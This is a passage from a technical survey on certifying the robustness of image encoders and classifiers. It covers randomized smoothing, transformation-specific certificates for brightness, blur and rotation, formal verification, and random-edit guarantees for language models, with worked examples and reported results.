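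Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very slow. Kumar and Goldstein instead output the sampled embedding with the lowest median distance to the others, which loosens the guarantee to 3R. The bound grows to 10R for distances such as cosine distance, which don't obey the usual triangle inequality. For embeddings of length 1, cosine distance is proportional to the square of Euclidean distance, so certifying the Euclidean distance and converting it at the end gives a slightly better factor of 3² = 9.

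Averaging the embeddings is simpler. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved that if every embedding has length 1, the average g satisfies

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (√(2/π) / σ) · ‖x − x′‖ ≈ (0.8 / σ) · ‖x − x′‖

The bound is the same for any number of dimensions. With σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.25 moves the average embedding by at most 0.40.

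They applied it to heads that assign an image to the nearest prototype, which is the average embedding of a few labelled examples of a class. If c₁ is the nearest prototype and c₂ the second nearest, the distance from g to the boundary between them is

m = (‖g − c₂‖² − ‖g − c₁‖²) / (2 ‖c₂ − c₁‖)

Dividing m by 0.8/σ gives the certified radius. If the prototypes are 0.8 apart and the embedding is 0.5 from one and 0.9 from the other, then m is 0.35 and the radius is 0.22. The paper's formula has the square of ‖c₂ − c₁‖ in the denominator, which appears to be a mistake. It would give a radius of 0.27 here, and it overstates the radius whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart. Anyone who reuses the method should therefore check the code.

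*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) later applied the same bound on average embeddings to the encoders of large pre-trained models.

### The Feature-Space Smoothing theorem

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also averages the embeddings but bounds their cosine similarity directly. The proof converts similarity into a score between 0 and 1, so the argument for votes applies to it.

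Let f be an encoder whose embeddings have length 1, and let x be the original image. Any other image t gets the score

s(t) = (1 + cos(f(t), f(x))) / 2

The score is 1 if t has the same embedding as x and 0 if its embedding points the opposite way. Let S(t) be the average of this score over noisy copies of t. S(x) measures how similar the embeddings of noisy copies of the original image x are to the embedding of x itself. If their average cosine similarity is 0.9, S(x) is 0.95.

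The next step limits how fast S can change as the image changes. For a given average score, S changes fastest if the score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, which is the worst case for a classifier too. In that case its rate of change is φ(Φ⁻¹(S))/σ, where φ is the height of the normal curve. This is large when S is near one half and small when S is near 0 or 1. The transformation Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale by exactly the opposite factor, 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(S)), so the two cancel out and the transformed score never changes by more than 1/σ per unit of distance:

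|Φ⁻¹(S(x′)) − Φ⁻¹(S(x))| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ / σ

An altered image x′ at a distance of at most d therefore has an average score of at least

S(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − d/σ)

The last step turns the score back into a similarity. Write f̂(x′) for the average embedding of the noisy copies of x′. All the individual embeddings have length 1, so the average of their cosine similarities with f(x) equals the dot product of f̂(x′) with f(x), which gives

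f̂(x′) · f(x) = 2S(x′) − 1

An average of vectors of length 1 has length at most 1. To get the cosine similarity, we divide the dot product by that length, which can only increase a positive number. Therefore

cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − d/σ) − 1

as long as Φ⁻¹(S(x)) is greater than d/σ, which keeps the right-hand side positive. Solving for the distance at which the bound reaches 0.5 gives the certified radius that Xia and colleagues report:

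R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − Φ⁻¹(0.75))

For a score of 0.95 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × (Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)) ≈ 0.5 × (1.645 − 0.674) ≈ 0.485. At a distance of 0.25, the cosine similarity is at least 2Φ(1.645 − 0.5) − 1, or about 0.75. The bound from Pautov and colleagues is weaker for the same image and distance because it allows the average embedding to move by 0.40, which could reduce the dot product from 0.90 to 0.50.

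The theorem compares the smoothed embedding of the altered image with the unsmoothed embedding of the original. The same bound holds for a system that smooths every input and therefore compares two smoothed embeddings. The proof works for any fixed reference direction, so we can replace f(x) with the direction of f̂(x). This cannot lower the average score, because no direction has a larger dot product with f̂(x) than the direction of f̂(x) itself.

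High similarities are much harder to certify. The invented X-ray certificate at the start guaranteed a similarity of 0.95 for changes up to 0.5. With σ = 0.5, that guarantee would require a score of about 0.998, meaning that the noisy copies have an average similarity of 0.997 with the clean X-ray. An image with a score of 0.95 can't be certified for a similarity of 0.95 at any radius, since the noise alone lowers its average similarity to 0.9.

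### Why the score needs a lower confidence limit

S(x) is an average over infinitely many noisy copies, so a computer can only estimate it from a sample. If the sample happens to contain too many copies that the encoder handles well, the estimate is too high and the certificate may be false. A valid certificate therefore has to use a number that the true score is very unlikely to fall below.

Hoeffding's inequality gives such a number, because every score lies between 0 and 1. For 99.9% confidence and an observed average of 0.95, with σ = 0.5, the results are:

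| Noisy copies | Lower limit on the score | Certified radius for cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | none |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 0.95 | 0.485 |

Confidence limits that account for how little the scores vary would usually lose less. Xia and colleagues estimate the score by averaging 10,000 samples, but they describe a lower confidence limit only for the classifier method they compare theirs with. Their radii are therefore safer to read as estimates than as certificates with a known error rate.

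The smoothed embedding is also an average that a deployed system can only approximate. If the noisy copies have an average similarity of 0.9 with the clean image, the average of eight embeddings typically differs from the true average by up to about 0.15, and the average of 10,000 by up to about 0.004. The theorem applies to the true average, so a system that uses eight copies must also allow for this error.

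### Helping a frozen encoder tolerate noise

Noise with σ = 0.5 is severe when pixels run from 0 to 1. An encoder trained on few such images will scatter their embeddings, which lowers the score and the radius. Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by training their networks on noisy images, but users of a frozen encoder can't do that.

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) placed a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of a frozen ImageNet classifier. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 4% to 33%, compared with 52% for a network trained on noisy images. When they had no access to the classifier's weights, they trained the denoiser using other classifiers and reached 31%. Training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's answers worked better than training it only to restore the pixels.

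The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as a single network, so a poor denoiser can't make the certificate false. But a denoiser that erases important detail lowers the winning class's share, which shrinks the radius, and it can also make the predicted class wrong.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, needed no new training. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. They ran a single denoising step from the stage where the model's noise level matched σ, then passed the result to an existing classifier. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71.1% at radius 0.5, 38.1% at 1.5, and 13.1% at 3.0. Networks trained specifically for smoothing did better at 3.0, with up to 23.4%.

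One denoising step gave better accuracy than the full multi-step process, probably because each extra step adds new noise and can destroy information about the original image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the distribution shift that the denoiser itself creates for the frozen network, since denoised images can differ from clean ones.

An adapter corrects the embedding instead of the image. Deng, Hong and colleagues (*Certifying Adapters*, 2024) run a small trainable network alongside the frozen encoder and add its output to the embedding. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an adapter raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.8% to 73.2% for an encoder already trained on noise. But the adapter was based on ResNet-18, which has several times as many weights as the ResNet-110 encoder, so it may have done much of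 the classification itself. Deng and colleagues also train adapters with class labels, which ties each one to a task, so a hospital with five heads might need five adapters and five sets of certificates.

Xia and colleagues combine the two approaches without using labels. They put a denoiser with about 10 million weights before the encoder and a second small network, called a mapper, after it. Both learn to bring the embeddings of noisy images closer to those of the clean originals, while the encoder stays frozen. The theorem then applies to the whole chain, provided the final embeddings are rescaled to length 1 before averaging.

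### Results for CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP

Xia and colleagues tested three frozen encoders trained on images and captions. For each encoder, they trained a denoiser and mapper on 5,000 photographs from 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They estimated certified radii for 2,500 other photographs from the same 50 classes, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives results for σ = 0.5. An image counts as certified if its similarity is guaranteed to stay above 0.5.

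| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius, with denoiser and mapper | Certified at 0.25, encoder alone | Certified at 0.25, with both | Certified at 0.5, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 2.6% | 94.3% | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 5.6% | 98.1% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 0.1% | 74.0% | 22.0% |

Without the added networks, no encoder had any images certified at 0.5. With the networks, halving the noise to 0.25 reduced the average radii to between 0.25 and 0.30.

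A similarity of 0.5 is a low standard for these encoders. In tests by Liu and colleagues, defocus blur made CLIP less accurate even though the similarity between its original and blurred embeddings stayed well above 0.5.

Xia and colleagues also searched for changes that would push the similarity below 0.5. At a distance of 2, their stronger attack failed on 98% of images for CLIP and 97% for SigLIP 2, but on only 30% for EVA-CLIP. Hardly any certificates reached even a distance of 0.75. The certificates for CLIP and SigLIP 2 may therefore be very conservative, although a better attack could narrow the gap.

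#### From similarity to a correct answer

A guarantee about similarity becomes a guarantee about a prediction if the head chooses the class or caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. Let a₁ be the image's similarity to the winner, a₂ its similarity to a competitor, and ρ the similarity between those two. The winner stays ahead if the smoothed vector of the altered image has a similarity to the clean one of more than

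γ = √( 1 − (a₁ − a₂)² / (2(1 − ρ)) )

The certified radius comes from the competitor with the highest γ, and has the same form as before:

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2))

If an image has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two class vectors at right angles, γ is 0.82. With a score of 0.95 and σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.14. If the image instead has similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 to two captions that have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, γ is 0.9995, and the same score gives no certificate.

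The experiments showed a similar difference between classes and captions. For classification, Xia and colleagues trained a small head on the 50 ImageNet classes and set σ to 0.5.

| Encoder with denoiser and mapper | Accuracy without smoothing | Smoothed accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 1.0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% | 50.0% | 0.82 |
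| SigLIP 2 | 97.7% | 91.3% | 81.3% | 64.0% | 1.14 |
| EVA-CLIP | 96.6% | 86.4% | 71.3% | 57.3% | 0.91 |

Ordinary randomized smoothing of the same systems gave similar results, with average radii of 0.83, 1.23 and 0.83. For CLIP, the average radius was 0.34 without either added network, 0.62 with the mapper, 0.73 with the denoiser, and 0.82 with both. These accuracies aren't comparable with the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues achieved on all of ImageNet, because 50 classes are easier to tell apart than 1,000.

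These radii are larger than the ones for the embeddings, which is surprising because even with class vectors at right angles and an image exactly on one of them, a score of 0.95 would give a radius of only about 0.30. The reason seems to be that the method smooths the vector the head produces, which moves much less under noise than the embedding does. If so, the larger radii hold only for the encoder combined with that particular head.

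The results for captions were much weaker. The task was to find the right caption for each of 5,000 photographs from the COCO collection, with no trained head. With σ = 0.25, the noise level that gave the largest average radii, the results were:

| Encoder with denoiser and mapper | Accuracy without smoothing | Smoothed accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.25 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
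| CLIP | 56.1% | 45.2% | 10.8% | 0.100 |
| SigLIP 2 | 67.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% | 0.141 |

Raising σ to 0.5 reduced CLIP's smoothed accuracy further, to 26.8%. Xia and colleagues attribute the weak results to captions that are too similar to one another. The denoiser and mapper may also have contributed, since they were trained on only 50 classes of ImageNet photographs.

### The cost of computing a certificate

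Every noisy copy requires another pass through the encoder. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies, using a 2019 graphics card and a network much smaller than today's large encoders. Center smoothing usually used about a million copies and took one to three minutes per input. Pautov and colleagues needed about half a second for 10,000 copies, but their network had only four convolutional layers.

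Using fewer copies lowers the largest certifiable radius. Even if a classifier gives the same answer for every copy, the radius at 99.9% confidence is at most 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. Many images have smaller radii anyway, so they lose less. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual causes minimal loss.

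Smoothing an encoder takes less computation than separately smoothing each classifier built on it, because the encoder processes the noisy copies once and every head can use the resulting average. Xia and colleagues tried this in LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Captioning an image took 0.53 seconds with one noisy copy, 0.89 seconds with eight, and 4.04 seconds with 64.

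With eight copies, the system resisted attacks well. Under one attack, smoothing with the denoiser and mapper raised LLaVA's image classification accuracy from 3.8% to 87.2%. But eight copies are too few for a useful certificate, and the attack could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255. On a 224 by 224 image, such changes can amount to a distance of 24, about 50 times the certified radii in the embedding experiments. The result is therefore good evidence that the system resists the attacks tested, but doesn't prove that it resists others.

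### How small the certified changes are

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, brightening the whole image by one grey level out of 255 is a change of size

√150,528 / 255 ≈ 388 / 255 ≈ 1.52

This is about three times SigLIP 2's average radius for embeddings and larger than all the average radii for ImageNet classification. A radius of 0.5 covers a uniform brightening of only a third of a grey level. Rounding every colour value to the nearest of the 256 levels typically moves an image by about 0.44, which is nearly CLIP's average radius of 0.455.

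A certified radius also needs a stated pixel scale. Carlini and colleagues' diffusion model uses pixels from −1 to 1, so they halved its radii to compare them with results on the usual scale of 0 to 1. Quoting the original radii without their scale would double the apparent robustness.

The certificate covers larger changes per pixel when fewer pixels change. A radius of 1.0 covers changing a single colour value by the full range, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. This may be useful against a few faulty pixels in a detector. But a new scanner or different lighting usually changes nearly every pixel, so even a faint difference adds up to a large distance.

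Higher resolution does not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information. Doubling an image's width and height allows roughly twice the noise and therefore twice the radius, but it also quadruples the number of pixels, so the distance an image moves when brightened by one grey level doubles too, to about 3.04.

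The small radii don't imply that brightening an image by one grey level would disturb these encoders. When smoothing adds independent noise to each pixel, the guarantee must cover changes in every direction, including the most damaging one, and uniform brightening is only one direction. Randomizing the brightness instead of the individual pixels can give a more useful guarantee against brightness changes.

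## Certifying against named changes such as rotation, blur and lighting

A single number can describe some shifts that alter every pixel. If a new lamp brightens every photograph, for example, that number is the increase in brightness. Randomized smoothing can vary this number at random instead of the individual pixels. The certificate then covers only that kind of change, but it covers changes large enough to see.

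### A certificate for brightness

Write φ(x, b) = x + b for the image x with b added to every pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The smoothed classifier now draws a random b for each copy of x, from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Brightening the image beforehand moves this distribution along, just as a pixel change moved the cloud of noisy copies, but in one dimension instead of 150,528. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, give the certified radius as

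R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is a lower limit on the winning class's probability and p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's. With σ = 0.3 and p_A = 0.9, p_B is at most 0.1, so

R = 0.15 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.38

The prediction stays the same for any uniform brightening or darkening of up to 38% of the pixel range, or about 98 grey levels out of 255. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest such change is a Euclidean distance of about 149. The average radii from pixel noise in the previous section were at most about 1.

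The bound on embeddings also applies to named changes. Suppose copies of an image with randomly changed brightness have an average cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original, which gives a score of 0.95. With σ = 0.3, the similarity stays above 0.5 for any brightness shift up to 0.3 × (Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)) ≈ 0.29, or 74 grey levels. With pixel noise of σ = 0.5, the same score guaranteed this only for shifts of up to about a third of one grey level.

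### Resolvable transformations

The calculation works because two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger shift. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, call a transformation resolvable if, for any two settings α and β, a single setting γ(α, β) has the same effect:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ(α, β))

γ must also be smooth and one-to-one in β. Smoothing requires this property because the deployment site applies one change to the input, and the smoothed system then applies its own random change to the result.

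A transformation is additive if applying it with parameter α and then β is the same as applying it once with α + β. Gaussian blur is additive in the square of its radius, so blurring with squared radius 4 and then 9 is the same as blurring once with squared radius 13. Blur can only increase, so Li, Rimanic and colleagues randomize it with exponential noise, which is never negative. For the same confidence and variance, exponential noise also gives a larger certified radius than Gaussian noise.

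Brightness and contrast together are resolvable but not additive. If each step adds b and then multiplies by e^k, two steps give

e^(k₂) · (e^(k₁) · (x + b₁) + b₂) = e^(k₁+k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂)

The contrast settings add up, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift, so the radius needs a correction.

### Why clipping breaks the brightness certificate

If a transformation is additive and allows negative settings, applying α and then −α must restore the original image. Real brightness changes often fail this test because an image file can't store values darker than black or brighter than white. Brightening a 0.9 pixel by 0.3 gives 1.0 instead of 1.2. Darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 rather than the original 0.9.

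The error can be large. Suppose a quarter of a 224 by 224 chest X-ray is black background, and the site's equipment darkens everything by 0.1. The background is already at 0, so it stays there. When the smoothed system adds 0.1, it restores the grey parts of the body but raises the background to 0.1. The result differs from the original by 0.1 × √12,544, or about 11, which is far more than any pixel-noise certificate in the previous section covers.

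The brightness formula that Li, Rimanic and colleagues use doesn't clip pixel values at black and white, so their certificate applies to a stored image only if the brightness change pushed no pixel past either limit. Their treatment of translation has a similar problem. They fill the empty border by reflection and call the result additive, but shifting the image back doesn't restore a column of pixels that was pushed out of the frame. Translation seems to be exactly additive only if the lost column re-enters on the other side.

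Gamma correction, which raises every pixel to a power, is a better model for some lighting changes. Black stays black and white stays white, so no pixel values get clipped. Raising to the power a and then b is the same as raising to the power ab, apart from small rounding errors.

### Rotation and scaling

Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice doesn't give quite the same picture as rotating it once by 30, and scaling has the same problem. In both cases, the moved pixels rarely land exactly on the grid, so software fills each position with a weighted average of its neighbours, and two rounds of averaging blur the image more than one.

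Li, Rimanic and colleagues therefore go back to pixel noise. They pick N angles α₁, …, α_N across the range and calculate a certified radius around each rotated image. If R is the smallest of these radii, the prediction holds for the whole range when

max over α of min over i of ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, αᵢ)‖ < R

Every possible rotation must lie close enough to one of the N rotations they checked. To bound this distance, they measure it at many intermediate angles and add an allowance for how much the image could change between those angles.

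Computing this bound took less than two seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, with 556 main angles and 200 points between neighbouring ones. The bound doesn't depend on the classifier, so it can be reused for other models. Running the classifier takes more computation, with up to 10,000 noisy copies for each main angle, though the procedure stops early once a result is clear.

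### What smoothing achieved

The table gives results from *TSS* on 500 ImageNet photographs. The attacks search for the most damaging setting within the range. An ordinary network got 74.4% of the unaltered photographs right.

| Change | Certified accuracy | Smoothed network under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
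| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation, up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, certified accuracy is nearly as high as accuracy under attack, so the proof underestimates robustness only slightly. The results for rotation and scaling look much worse. The smoothed network resisted rotations no better than the ordinary one, and it was 13 points worse under scaling, probably because the pixel noise reduces accuracy so much. All the smoothed networks had extra training on altered images, so a frozen encoder may do worse.

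Many changes, such as zoom blur or snow, have no convenient formula. Hao and colleagues train a surrogate, a second network that imitates the change, in the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x))

F₁ encodes the setting θ, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns their sum back into an image. Adding noise to both this internal sum and θ makes the surrogate resolvable, but it shrinks the certified radius, dividing it by a factor M* that grows with the mismatch between the surrogate's responses to the two kinds of change. Strictly speaking, the certificate covers only the surrogate's version of snow. Hao and colleagues derive a bound on the effect of the approximation error and conclude that the effect is negligible in practice, but a hospital or car maker would need to check that on its own images.

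*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) estimates numerically how fast the smoothed probability can fall as the setting of a resolvable change varies, so it doesn't need a new formula for each change. It then adds up the possible losses along a path from "no change" to the setting of interest. If the total is too small to bring the winning class's probability down to one half, the prediction is certified. For additive changes with Gaussian noise, the method gives the usual certified radius.

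They compared the three methods on ImageNet:

| Change | *General Lipschitz* | *TSS* | *GSmooth* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Contrast, factor 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% | – | 67% |
| Gaussian blur, 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% | 0% |
| Translation, up to 56 pixels each way | 49% | 28% | 45% |

*General Lipschitz* also certified 66% of images for gamma correction with powers from 1 to 2. Its weakness is that it estimates the rate of change by sampling and interpolating on a grid. An error in that estimate could make a certificate false, as could the usual sampling error in the class probability.

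The more recent *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) uses a related method, averaging a radar classifier's predictions over synthetic views of the target. In tests, this method resisted attacks better than pixel noise did, and accuracy on clean images also improved, but these results don't certify robustness. Recent work on proofs for rotation has mostly taken a different approach.

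### Proofs without random sampling

Neural network verification calculates limits on every neuron's output, layer by layer, for a whole range of inputs. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the prediction holds for the entire range. This guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling, and the deployed system doesn't need to process noisy copies of each input.

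The range of inputs that rotation produces is hard to describe because each pixel's value follows an irregular curve as the angle changes. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a tool that encloses each curve between two straight lines. It fits the lines to a few sampled angles, then moves them far enough apart to contain the curve at every angle in between. Splitting the range of angles into narrower pieces makes the lines fit better. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, narrowing the pieces from 6 degrees to 1 raised the certified share from 86% to 98%.

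Super-DeepG certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 74%. It took 1.9 seconds per image, while its predecessor took about 40 minutes to reach the same result. On Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, it certified 18% against rotations of up to 5 degrees, for a network with no special training against rotation.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends verification to several geometric changes at once. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend it to movements of the camera, for flat scenes such as road signs and runways. The share of handwritten digits they could verify fell quickly as the camera turned sideways:

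| Largest turn | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

For a network that judges whether a runway is visible, Durand and colleagues verified 16% of images for camera movements of 10 cm and only 1% for rotations of 1 degree. They verified no images for traffic-sign networks, but 178 of those checks timed out. Loose linear bounds can also leave a robust image unverified, but they attribute the traffic-sign result mainly to the networks, which had also done badly in earlier tests with simple pixel changes.

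### Letting a generator define the change

Nobody can write a formula for snowfall. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generative model that has learned the change from examples. The generator G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and draws a changed version of x. The set of changes is everything it can draw with a limited z:

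S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Here μ and σ are networks that adapt the range to each image. Wu and colleagues join the generator and the classifier into one network that takes z as its input. A verifier then checks whether any allowed z changes the predicted class.

Image generators often end in an S-shaped function, which most verifiers handle badly. Wu and colleagues first enclose each S-curve between straight lines. If the verifier finds a failure in this approximation, they check whether the real network also fails at that point. If it doesn't, they tighten the lines around that point and run the verifier again.

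When the generator is wrong, the proof still holds, but only for the images the generator can produce. A certificate based on a generator that has learned only light snow doesn't cover a blizzard. A generator that draws unrecognizable pictures can make a good classifier fail certification. Wu and colleagues point out that a failure produces a picture, which a person can inspect to see which network is at fault. A successful proof gives no sign that the generator has left images out.

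Theory is of limited help. A well-trained generator of this type can probably produce, for some allowed z, an image within a small distance β of a real changed image. For the guarantee to cover the real image, the classifier must also withstand the remaining difference. The result also assumes that the real pairs resemble the training pairs, which is doubtful at a new site. The bound δ is hard to interpret too, because the same value permits different amounts of snow for different images and generators.

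These proofs involve networks far smaller than DINOv3-7B, which has seven billion weights. Wu and colleagues verified classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 28 and 32 pixels wide. The 2024 verification competition included a benchmark called dist_shift and other image tests, including CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The organizers limited each benchmark to six hours in total, so a set of 100 questions allows an average of 3.6 minutes for each.

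Verifiers can also have bugs. Brix and colleagues report that the competition version of Marabou, one of the leading tools, could certify a vision transformer as safe when a counterexample should have existed. The fault came from an external optimizer it used. Many current encoders are vision transformers, so checking important proofs with a second tool would be sensible.

### Language models under random edits

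Text also varies in harmless ways, such as a different list style or a typing error. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights under random edits of this kind. The edits changed the prompt's layout or added typos, markup and invisible characters. They didn't include paraphrases, so the results don't cover ordinary rewording.

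The tasks had a fixed set of answers, and the model's last layer acts like a linear head, with a weight vector for each answer. The margin ρ is the distance from the embedding to the boundary with the nearest wrong answer. Random edits change the margin by μ on average, with variance ν. By Chebyshev's inequality, the answer is correct for at least a share 1 − φ of the edits if

ρ ≥ −μ + √(ν/φ)

If edits reduce the margin by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.4, a guarantee for 90% of edits needs a margin of at least 0.5 + 0.4 × √10, or about 1.76.

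Zhou and colleagues chose tasks on which edits did noticeable harm. On average, this test certified 8% to 9% of examples for layout changes and 9% to 32% for text edits, depending on the model. They then trained a linear correction that uses the embedding to predict the average shift and subtracts it. The certified shares rose to 17% to 56% for layout and 14% to 64% for text, but accuracy on unedited prompts fell by 1% to 16% on average. Because the correction works on the final scores, someone with a frozen text encoder and a linear head could also try it.

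A second version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality and certifies fewer examples. For a 90% guarantee, it requires a margin larger than the biggest shift any edit in the assumed range can cause. An example that passes would survive every edit in that range, so treating the edits as random doesn't help this version certify more examples.

Extending the result to new prompts weakens the guarantee further. Zhou and colleagues used 15% of 200 examples for this, or 30 per task. With 30 examples, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence subtracts about 25 percentage points from the certified share. If 60% of the 30 are certified, the guaranteed accuracy on new, randomly edited prompts is 0.9 × (0.60 − 0.25), or about 32%.

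A guarantee for 90% of random edits also allows errors on the other 10%. If one hospital's software always exports reports in a layout from that 10%, the model can get the same report wrong every time. The brightness certificate, by contrast, covers every setting up to its radius. Its 0.1% error rate in *TSS* is the chance that random sampling produced a false certificate, not the share of brightness settings that may fail.

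### Choosing a method

The simplest option is to test every possible setting. JPEG software usually offers 100 quality levels, and a stored image can become brighter or darker by at most 255 whole grey levels. If an encoder processes every version, with clipping and rounding included, the largest change in its output is an exact certificate for that image. Checking 100 quality levels takes 100 passes, while *TSS* used 100,000 random copies per image for its resolvable changes.

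When a change has continuous settings, or too many to check one by one, smoothing suits large encoders if the change has a resolvable formula and the system can run the extra passes. Rotation and scaling are harder to certify. Super-DeepG gives a proof with no sampling error for a small network, but for a large encoder the realistic choice is pixel noise, which greatly reduces accuracy. A surrogate or generator makes sense only if there are real before-and-after pairs to test it on. Guarantees for random edits suit changes that vary from one input to the next and are poorly suited to a fixed change of equipment.

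Separate certificates don't combine, so one for brightness and another for blur don't cover an image that is both brighter and blurrier, which a new scanner may well produce. Li, Rimanic and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet photographs against blur, translation, brightness and contrast together, over narrower ranges than those in the table above.

A hospital could check whether such a certificate covers a new scanner by imaging the same objects on the old and new machines, finding the transformation settings that best turn one image into the other, and measuring the remaining difference. That difference will probably be too large, because the combined certificates in *TSS* that allow leftover pixel changes do so only up to a Euclidean distance of 0.05, about a ninth of what rounding pixel values to 256 levels typically causes.

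## Applying an encoder's certificate to new tasks and new data

A certificate for an embedding bounds how far the embedding can move, but most users want to know whether a prediction can change. Working that out from the bound takes a separate calculation for each new head. On new data, such as an image from a new scanner, a certificate can be valid even when the prediction is wrong, because it guarantees only that the prediction won't change.

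### Combining an encoder's bound with a head's margin

A linear head has a weight vector w for each class. It multiplies each one by the embedding z to get a score, w · z, and predicts the class with the highest score. If that class is y, the head's margin is the distance from z to the nearest point where another class would draw level:

m = min over j ≠ y of (w_y · z − w_j · z) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves that the prediction does not change if the embedding z moves by less than m, because moving z by a distance d changes the gap between two scores by at most d · ‖w_y − w_j‖.

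The hypothetical X-ray certificate introduced at the start guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 for pixel changes below 0.5, so embeddings of length 1 move by at most 0.32. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the head's weights are (1, 0) for pneumonia and (0, 1) for healthy, so ‖w_y − w_j‖ = √2.

| X-ray | Embedding | Gap between scores | Margin | Prediction guaranteed? |
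|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.68 | 0.48 | Yes |
| B | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.20 | 0.14 | No |

The head predicts pneumonia for both patients, and the encoder's certificate is equally strong for both, but the certificate guarantees the prediction only for A. Doubling all the head's weights would make the head more confident but wouldn't increase its margin, because the gap and ‖w_y − w_j‖ would both double.

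A hospital that adds a head for another disease can reuse the encoder's certificate and calculate only the new margins. If the certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false and five heads share it, the chance that a false certificate causes any of their guarantees to fail is also 0.1%. With five separately computed certificates, that chance could be as high as 0.5%. Tasks whose possible answers are very similar gain less from sharing. Feature-Space Smoothing, for example, certified far fewer COCO captions than ImageNet classes.

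### How an encoder's sensitivity limits a head's loss

Nern and colleagues also bound a head's average loss, the quantity that training minimises. The robust loss is the average loss when every image undergoes the most damaging change allowed. With a probability of at least 1 − ρ,

robust loss − ordinary loss ≤ C · ‖W‖ · S + B · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

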